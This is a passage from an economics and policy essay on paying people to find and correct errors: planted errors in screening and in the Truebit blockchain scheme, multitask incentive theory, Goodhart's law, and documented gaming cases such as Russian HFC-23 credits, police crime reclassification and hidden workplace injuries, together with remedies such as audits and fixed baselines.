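|---|---|---|
| Reward of 50, nothing planted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reward of 200, nothing planted | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Reward of 50, errors planted up to a total of 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

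If the real error rate is 0.1% and no errors are planted, the reward would have to rise to 1,000 to make checking worthwhile, and checkers might create errors themselves to collect a reward that large. A principal who plants errors only has to plant a few more. The total error rate, real and planted, should be somewhat above 2%, because checkers gain nothing by checking at exactly 2% and miss some errors even when they look. If they miss one in five, the total has to reach 2.5%.

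Inspectors can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in the early 1970s. If testers find 80% of the planted errors and 20 real ones, there were probably about 25 real ones to begin with, so about five are left. The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones.

The economist David Rahman applied the same idea to supervisors in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). In his model, the principal occasionally and secretly tells a worker to slack off, then pays the supervisor for reporting it. Duflo and colleagues didn't need to do this in Gujarat, because pollution already varied unpredictably and repeat readings could show whether the auditor had measured it.

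### Fictitious bombs in real luggage

Airports plant errors with software called threat image projection, which occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat presses a button and then sees a message that it was fictitious. The software also alerts screeners when they miss one, and records their results.

Screeners earn a wage whether or not they find anything, so part of the problem is keeping their attention. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar effect among newly trained American airport screeners. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found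 that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that some of the misses were hasty button presses. But in later experiments by Wolfe's group, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

Wolfe's group also found that people missed fewer rare targets after a short burst of frequent ones with feedback, but they raised more false alarms. If fictitious threats increase the share of harmless bags that a screener flags from 5% to 8%, staff at a lane handling 1,000 bags a day have to search 30 more, which takes an hour and a half at three minutes each.

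A more serious danger is that screeners learn to recognise the fictitious images. In the earlier example, suppose a quick skim costs 0.2 and catches every planted error but no real ones. Skimming earns 0.015 × 50 − 0.2 = 0.55 on average, while a full check only breaks even. Checkers would skim, and the principal would see excellent results while the real errors got through. An airport needs to keep changing its images and base them on the weapons people try to smuggle.

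Fictitious images also can't prepare screeners for threats that don't appear in bags. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although airports had used fictitious images for years. One investigator had a fake bomb taped to his back. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration had incomplete records of how screeners did on the images. Without good records, the images can still keep screeners alert, but managers can't tell which screeners need more training.

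Unlike a picture on a screen, a physical test item has to be removed after the test. In January 2010, Slovak police tested airport security by hiding real explosives in passengers' luggage and failed to retrieve one sample. The passenger unknowingly flew to Dublin with about 90 grams of explosive in his bag, and Irish police arrested him a few days later. Errors planted in medical records, accounts or software could also do harm if left in place, so the principal should keep a list of every planted error and fix whatever the checkers miss before anyone relies on the work.

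### Forced errors in outsourced computing

Truebit, a system that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner described in *A Scalable Verification Solution for Blockchains* (2017), plants errors automatically. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, and large calculations on it are expensive because so many of them repeat the work. Truebit lets a customer pay one computer, the solver, to do the calculation and publish the answer, which anyone may check. If a checker objects, the checker and solver narrow their disagreement to a single step, which the blockchain can repeat with little computation to see who is right.

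Solvers who expect to get caught won't cheat, but then checkers find nothing and leave, and cheating becomes safe again. Truebit therefore sometimes forces solvers to give a wrong answer:

- The solver chooses a secret number and publishes a coded version, so that it can't change the number later.
- The blockchain then produces another number that nobody could have predicted.
- The two numbers together determine whether the solver must submit a wrong answer. The solver can work this out, but the checkers can't.
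- After the checkers have had time to object, the solver reveals the secret number. If the error was forced, the solver pays no penalty, and the checkers who caught it receive a jackpot.

If Truebit forces an error in one task in 1,000 and a check costs 1 unit, a lone checker needs a jackpot of at least 1,000 units to break even. Customers fund the jackpots through a fee on every task.

With several checkers, an equal split would encourage people to use false names. Someone competing with one other checker would get half of the jackpot under one name but two-thirds under two. Truebit instead halves each checker's payment for every extra checker, so that when k checkers catch the error, each gets

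J / 2^(k − 1)

where J is the full jackpot. Under this rule, someone competing with one other checker gets J/2 under one name and 2 × J/4, which is the same, under two. A third name lowers the total to 3 × J/8.

This protection is expensive. For three checkers to earn 1,000 each, the full jackpot has to be 4,000, and each forced error costs 3,000. Spread over 1,000 tasks, that adds 3 to the price of a calculation that costs about 1. Any scheme that pays three people to repeat a calculation has to cover their costs, but a customer might reasonably prefer a small risk of a wrong answer to paying four times as much.

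The scheme also depends on the solver keeping its number secret. A solver that could prove to the checkers that no forced error was due could persuade them not to look, and then cheat. Truebit discourages this by letting anyone who learns the number early claim part of the solver's deposit. But a solver can still act as a checker under another name, since it won't report itself. If its second account claims a share of the reward whenever an error is forced, an honest checker who needed 1,000 receives only 500 and may stop checking.

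Ed Felten, a computer scientist who co-founded the blockchain company Offchain Labs, proposed a cheaper test in 2019 that doesn't require wrong answers. The solver initially hides its answer. Each checker works out the answer and combines it with a private code, and in a small share of tasks the result means the checker must reply. Only someone who knows the answer can tell when a reply is due, and a checker who fails to send one loses a deposit. If replies are due in 1% of tasks and the deposit is 100, skipping a check that costs 1 saves nothing on average. The checkers still need pay to take part, and a group of them can defeat the test if one member does the calculation and shares the answer.

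## How measures of correction are gamed

A principal usually doesn't know how many errors there are to find unless it planted them, so it has to reward something it can count, such as reports filed, faults repaired or months without an accident. People can often improve these numbers without correcting anything, and a bonus tied to them can leave the principal worse off than paying no bonus.

### Effort moves to whatever counts

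Some of the damage involves no dishonesty. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes the employee work harder at it, but also draws time away from the others.

Suppose a technician will work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. With no prevention, 100 faults occur each week. Each hour of prevention, up to 20 hours, stops four of them, and each repair takes an hour.

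| Hours spent on prevention | Faults that occur | Faults repaired | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

A technician on a fixed wage has no reason to refuse if the employer asks for 20 hours of prevention. If the employer adds even a tiny bonus for each repair, the technician spends all 40 hours on repairs. The number of repairs doubles, and 60 faults remain.

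Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case of this. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the employee can move effort freely between tasks, the best bonus for the measured task is zero, even if the employer can measure that task perfectly.

In less extreme cases the employee gives up only some prevention. If the employer counts repairs accurately, the rule is

best bonus = value of one more repair − (value of an hour of prevention × hours of prevention it displaces)

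If a repair is worth 10, an hour of prevention is worth 16 and each extra repair takes half an hour away from prevention, the best bonus per repair is 10 − 8 = 2. If each repair takes three-quarters of an hour away, the best bonus is −2, which is a charge. The technician could avoid the charge by not recording repairs, so the employer should pay no bonus. If the count depends partly on luck and the technician dislikes risk, any positive bonus should be smaller. Repairs sometimes teach people how to prevent faults, and then the best bonus is above 10.

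One remedy is to split the job, giving measurable tasks such as repair to one person with a strong bonus, and the rest, including prevention, to somebody on a fixed wage. No bonus then draws the second person away from preventing errors, but the first earns more whenever the second fails. Many jobs can't be split. Prendergast (1999), in a survey of research on incentives, notes that the theory predicts employers will rarely use explicit performance pay for complex jobs.

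### Measures that track value until somebody pays for them

Employers often choose a measure because it has gone along with good results in the past, but *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (George Baker, 1992) shows why this isn't enough. Factories that fix the most hazards may also have the fewest accidents because they are well managed. A bonus for fixing hazards doesn't make anyone a better manager, though. It encourages whatever raises the count most easily, so the employer needs to know whether the actions that raise the count also improve safety.

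Suppose a unit of effort on serious hazards is worth 10 to the employer and adds 1 to the count, while a unit on trivial hazards is worth 1 and adds 3. Each kind of effort costs the employee half its square. The best bonus per hazard is then

(10 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (1² + 3²) = 1.3

Under the best bonus, the employee puts 1.3 units of effort into serious hazards and 3.9 into trivial ones. After subtracting the cost of that effort, the employer and employee together gain 8.45, about a sixth of the 50.5 they would gain if the employer could pay for safety itself. A bonus of 5 would give them a combined loss of 60, because the employee would put so much effort into trivial hazards.

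The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in 1975, when he warned that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: the highest scores are partly luck. If luck and true quality vary equally between hospital wards, a ward that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better.
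- Extremal: a pattern that holds in the normal range fails outside it. A firm that cuts the time it takes to close complaints from 30 days to 10 may be working better, but if it gets down to an hour, probably nobody is investigating them.
- Causal: the principal changes the measure without changing what it cares about. A firm can set its software to close old complaints automatically, and its closure rate will rise.
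- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this list, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional category has little to do with Goodhart's original point. The second objection seems right, but regression still matters to anyone who pays for top scores, and only an exact measure avoids it. The adversarial category is broad, and it includes most of the cases below.

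Chasing a poor measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that which of these happens depends on how often very large gaps arise between the measure and the goal. If such gaps aren't rare enough, the highest scores come mostly from them, and pushing for still higher scores can do harm. This is a reason to cap the bonus one person can earn from an extraordinary score. A sequel, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal.

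### Creating errors in order to fix them

The best-documented case of people creating a problem so that they could be paid to solve it comes from two Russian chemical plants. Both made the refrigerant HCFC-22, and making it produces HFC-23 as a waste gas. They also made sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas, some of which escapes as waste. Both waste gases warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide.

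Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the plants could earn credits for destroying their HFC-23 waste and sell them to countries or companies that needed to cut emissions. SEI's *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015) reports that a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that credits for one tonne of carbon dioxide still sold for more than €10 in mid-2011. The credits for destroying a tonne of HFC-23 were therefore worth over €117,000, and a plant could burn it for much less.

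A plant making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant might produce 200 tonnes of the waste gas HFC-23, a rate of 2%. If it ran the process badly enough to raise the rate to 4%, it could earn another €23 million. The first projects used an international method with safeguards against deliberately producing more waste gas. In June 2011 the projects dropped the safeguards and backdated the change to January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, both plants' output of both waste gases rose abruptly to levels they had never reached.

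Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, who discovered the pattern, also found no matching rise in the plants' useful output. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful production to 16.9%. Schneider estimated that 28 million to 33 million of the 54 million credits the plants earned were excess, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

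The plants did burn the extra waste. The harm came from the buyers, who could emit more because they held credits for reductions that weren't real. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the Russian government had little reason to object, because Russian industry had shrunk so much after the fall of the Soviet Union that the country could easily meet its own target. The host country also approved 97% of credits under the scheme without international oversight.

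Outside auditors didn't stop the gaming either. The plants originally reported that existing incinerators already destroyed some of the HFC-23, which would reduce the credits they could claim. In 2011 the plants said this was inaccurate and that they had destroyed none. Two different auditing firms had each confirmed one of these contradictory accounts.

A sudden change at two plants could have other causes, but a parallel scheme in developing countries had already produced similar behaviour. The campaign group EIA describes plants that produced less HFC-23 while they couldn't claim credits and more once they could. One stopped making the refrigerant until it became eligible for credits again.

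### Giving errors another name

Reclassifying an error is often easier than creating or preventing one. In December 2025 the Republican staff of the US House Oversight Committee accused Pamela Smith, the police chief of Washington, DC, of pressing commanders to manipulate crime data so that crime would look low. Their report, *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), relied on interviews with eight current or former district commanders. In one example, police recorded assaults with a deadly weapon as "endangerment with a firearm", a lesser offence, according to FOX 5 DC's *House Oversight Committee report raises allegations about MPD crime data*. Smith had announced her resignation, which she said had nothing to do with pressure from Congress.

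The federal prosecutor's office also found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports, though neither inquiry found grounds for criminal charges (Associated Press, 2025). House Oversight Democrats replied with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), which argues that the evidence shows a large fall in crime since 2023.

Both sides could be partly right. Suppose serious assaults fall from 1,000 to 900, while the share that police downgrade rises from 5% to 15%. The recorded number then falls from 950 to 765, a drop of 19%, although assaults really fell by only 10%. The interviews are good evidence that commanders felt pressure, but finding out how much of the recorded fall was false requires checking the underlying reports.

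The Los Angeles Times did such a check and reported in 2014 that the city's police department had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences over a year. With correct classification, the number of serious assaults would have been almost 14% higher. The department blamed honest mistakes, while some officers described pressure to meet targets for reducing crime. Honest mistakes should run in both directions, so an audit should also count the minor offences that police wrongly recorded as serious.

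### Filling a quota

Rewarding people for making a set number of corrections encourages trivial ones. In October 2020 the cloud computing company DigitalOcean offered a T-shirt to people who submitted four changes to open source software projects during the month. Maintainers received a flood of worthless submissions, many of which only added a word or two to a project's documentation. One maintainer, Domenic Denicola, wrote that he and his colleagues had closed 11 in one day on one project. Within days, DigitalOcean restricted the offer to projects that had chosen to take part.

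A T-shirt is a small prize, but the changes take almost no effort to make. The same calculation applies at work. Suppose employees lose a bonus of 100 if they file fewer than four hazard reports a month, and they value the time and trouble of inventing a report at 2. An employee who has noticed one real hazard will invent three more, because effort worth 6 protects a bonus of 100. In a department of 50 such people, the safety officer receives 200 reports a month, 150 of them useless. At 15 minutes each, reading the useless ones wastes 37.5 hours a month.

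The quota can also delay real reports. An employee who notices six hazards in March has reason to file four and keep two for April. A payment for each report would avoid this, but invalid bounty claims and the minor violations that firms disclosed to the EPA suggest it would still reward trivial reports.

### Paying for silence

Some employers pay a bonus for a month or a year without a recorded injury. This gives workers a reason to be careful, but also a reason to hide injuries. If each member of a crew of 20 gets $100 for an injury-free month, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs the other 19 a total of $1,900. Even a worker who doesn't care about the money may keep quiet to avoid their anger.

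The contractor Shaw Group earned safety bonuses for work at the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants. Its safety manager, Walter Cardin, kept injuries out of the records. At his trial, prosecutors presented more than 80 injuries from 2004 to 2006 that he had failed to record properly, including broken bones and torn ligaments. The company had collected over $2.5 million in bonuses. It later repaid twice that amount, and in 2013 a judge sentenced Cardin to six and a half years in prison.

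Comparing minor injuries with ones that are hard to hide can help show whether work has become safer or people are just reporting less. Jan Boone and Jan van Ours made this comparison for a group of rich countries in *Are Recessions Good for Workplace Safety?* (2006). Reported accidents fell when unemployment rose, but deaths didn't. They concluded that workers were reporting fewer injuries because they feared for their jobs. An employer can make the same comparison after introducing a bonus, though most have too few deaths or amputations to notice a change. A determined manager can also hide fairly serious injuries, such as the broken bones at Shaw.

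### Why a count of reports can mislead

The number of error reports depends on how openly people report errors as well as on how many errors occur. This made NASA's figures hard to interpret, and it is also a problem for bonuses that reward either more reports or fewer.

| Situation | Errors | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Fewer errors and more openness | 60 | 50% | 30 |
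| More errors and no change in openness | 150 | 20% | 30 |

In the second row, errors have fallen by 40% but reports have risen by half, so a real improvement looks like a decline. A bonus for fewer reports would penalise that improvement. A bonus for more reports would reward the organisation equally in the second row and in the third, where it has become worse.

Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units for a 1996 article. She expected well-run teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership had higher recorded error rates, probably because nurses there were more willing to discuss mistakes. Eight units are too few to be sure, though other observations in the study supported this explanation.

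An organisation can separate the two causes by estimating the share of errors that people report. Suppose auditors search independently and find 12 errors, six of which staff had already reported. This suggests that staff report about half of all errors, so 30 reports imply about 60 errors. The estimate is too low if auditors and staff both tend to notice obvious errors and miss subtle ones.

Police records in England and Wales show how large the effect can be. In 2014 inspectors compared what victims had told the police with what the police had recorded, and estimated that forces failed to record 19% of crimes. They blamed poor training and supervision as well as pressure to meet targets. Inspectors later estimated that forces were recording about 92% of crimes, up from 80.5%. That improvement alone would raise recorded crime by about 15%. Recorded violence rose steeply after 2014, but a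 large household survey that doesn't depend on the police showed no similar rise.

### Weaker or less predictable rewards

The simplest defence against gaming is to pay less for the measured result, but this also weakens the incentive to do the work. According to Oeko-Institut (2014), the price of carbon credits had fallen below €1 by 2014, which removed most of the temptation to make extra waste gas, but some projects might also have stopped destroying the gases they already produced.

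Cutting a bonus can drive out honest work before faked work. If an honest repair costs an employee 8 and a fake one costs 3, a bonus of 10 covers either, but a bonus of 5 covers only the fake. Weak incentives therefore suit people who would do most of the work anyway, like the technician on a fixed wage. They work much less well for a chemical plant that loses money on every tonne of gas it destroys.

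Keeping a measure secret, or changing it often, makes gaming harder because people don't know what to aim at. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, knew the official emissions test in detail, so they wrote software that recognised the test and cut pollution while it was running. On the road, some of the company's diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing cars on ordinary roads.

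Suppose an employee has two tasks and the employer will reward only one, chosen afterwards by coin toss. Putting all the effort into one task earns either 100 or nothing, while dividing it equally earns 50 for certain. An employee who dislikes risk will divide the effort. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) shows that schemes like this can outperform transparent ones, although they expose employees to more risk.

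The employer has to keep its choice of measure secret. If the employee can guess it correctly 60% of the time, concentrating on one task earns 60 on average, and some people will take the gamble. Staff may also suspect that the employer chooses whichever measure lets it pay least, so the employer should commit to a random draw before it sees the results. Changing the measure every year also makes it impossible to tell whether performance has improved.

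### Audits

Random audits can be deep because they cover only a few cases. Write b for the bonus, k for the cost of faking a correction, f for the fine if an audit exposes the fake and a for the chance of an audit. An employee who is caught also loses the bonus, so faking doesn't pay if

a ≥ (b − k) / (b + f)

If the bonus is 50, faking a correction costs 5 and the fine is 400, the employer needs to audit only 10% of corrections to remove the profit from faking. If an audit costs 100, that adds an average of 10 to the cost of each correction. But if the employer can only withhold the bonus, it has to audit 90%, which adds an average of 90, more than the bonus itself.

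People respond to audits by keeping their paperwork in order. An auditor who reads only the paperwork will miss carefully documented fakes and unrecorded errors. The English inspectors were able to find unrecorded errors because they started from victims' calls. In Washington, the interim police chief said that an independent audit team would examine crime reports, according to an April 2026 letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026). The team belongs to the police department, so its independence will depend on who chooses the cases and who sees the results. Outside checks can fail too, since the Russian plants' contradictory documents had both passed one.

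### Baselines fixed in advance

A baseline is the level from which a principal measures improvement. If the refrigerant plant in the earlier example can earn credits only up to its historical 200 tonnes of waste, it earns nothing extra by making 400 tonnes. In November 2011, the scheme for developing countries lowered its limit on creditable waste from 3% of refrigerant output to 1%.

People can inflate a baseline if they know about it in advance. Suppose a team learns in June that next year it will earn 10 for each fault below this year's total. By letting 20 extra faults through now, it can earn an extra 200 next year. Resetting the baseline every year gives teams a reason to hold back, because a large improvement this year means a harder target next year. The principal should therefore take the baseline from records that predate any talk of a scheme and keep it for several years, accepting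 that it will become out of date. People can also revise old records, as the Russian plants did with their account of what they had burned before.

China later ran its own scheme for HFC-23. It paid less than the international one and admitted only existing plants, so nobody could profit by building a plant to produce the waste gas. The scheme eliminated 98% of the emissions from 11 participants, according to UN documents cited by Inside Climate News (2021). But a scheme limited to existing plants gives newer ones no payment for destroying the gas.

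Using atmospheric measurements, Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world had emitted about 15,900 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2018, while countries' reported reductions implied about 2,400. Other plants could have released the gas, so the gap doesn't show that the participating plants lied, but it does show why a principal needs a measure that the people it pays can't influence.

China has since required plants to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, and to pause production if their destruction and storage equipment stops working, according to IGSD (2024). Extra waste now costs a plant money instead of earning it. Plants are now tempted to vent the gas secretly, so the government has to look for leaks instead of checking claims.

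### Paying for severity

Paying according to an error's seriousness discourages trivial reports. Suppose a trivial error costs $2 to find and would do $100 of harm, while a serious one costs $60 to find and would do $10,000 of harm. If every error earns a flat $10, people profit from reporting trivial errors and ignore serious ones. If the payment is instead 1% of the harm, a trivial error earns $1, which is less than it costs to find, and a serious one earns $100.

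Somebody has to judge how serious each error is, and people will exaggerate. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays hospitals more for patients with more severe illnesses. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner studied patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share that hospitals placed in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 at for-profit hospitals and 37 at hospitals that had converted to for-profit ownership. Patients may have become somewhat sicker, but that wouldn't easily explain why the increase varied so much with ownership.

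Paying finders more for more severe errors gives them a reason to wait while the harm grows, as the SEC's awards do. The principal can reduce the payment for late reports, but it then has to work out when the finder first knew about the error.

### Judgement by a person

A manager who knows the work can often recognise a fake repair or a pointless report. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows how firms can use such judgements to offset the distortions of imperfect measures. But courts can't check these judgements, so a firm can falsely claim that the work was poor and keep the bonus. Employees therefore have to rely on the firm wanting to keep their trust.

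Suppose a firm promises employees a bonus of 30 for good judgement in choosing what to fix. If their future trust is worth 36 to the firm, it pays the bonus. Now suppose the firm finds a better objective measure, which it could fall back on if trust broke down. Trust might then be worth only 27, and the firm would do better to break its promise. Better measurement can therefore destroy a useful system of judgement. Baker and colleagues find that a more accurate measure can also have the opposite effect, by making the whole relationship more valuable and so giving the firm more reason to keep its promise.

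Employees can also game a manager's judgment, by flattering the manager or spending time on visible problems. Many managers avoid arguments by giving nearly everyone a good rating, which removes most of the incentive. And a manager may want the false number, and can press for it without a bonus formula. In Washington, according to the congressional report, the chief threatened and punished commanders who brought her news of rising crime. The person who judges how well others report errors shouldn't be someone whose own reputation suffers from those reports.
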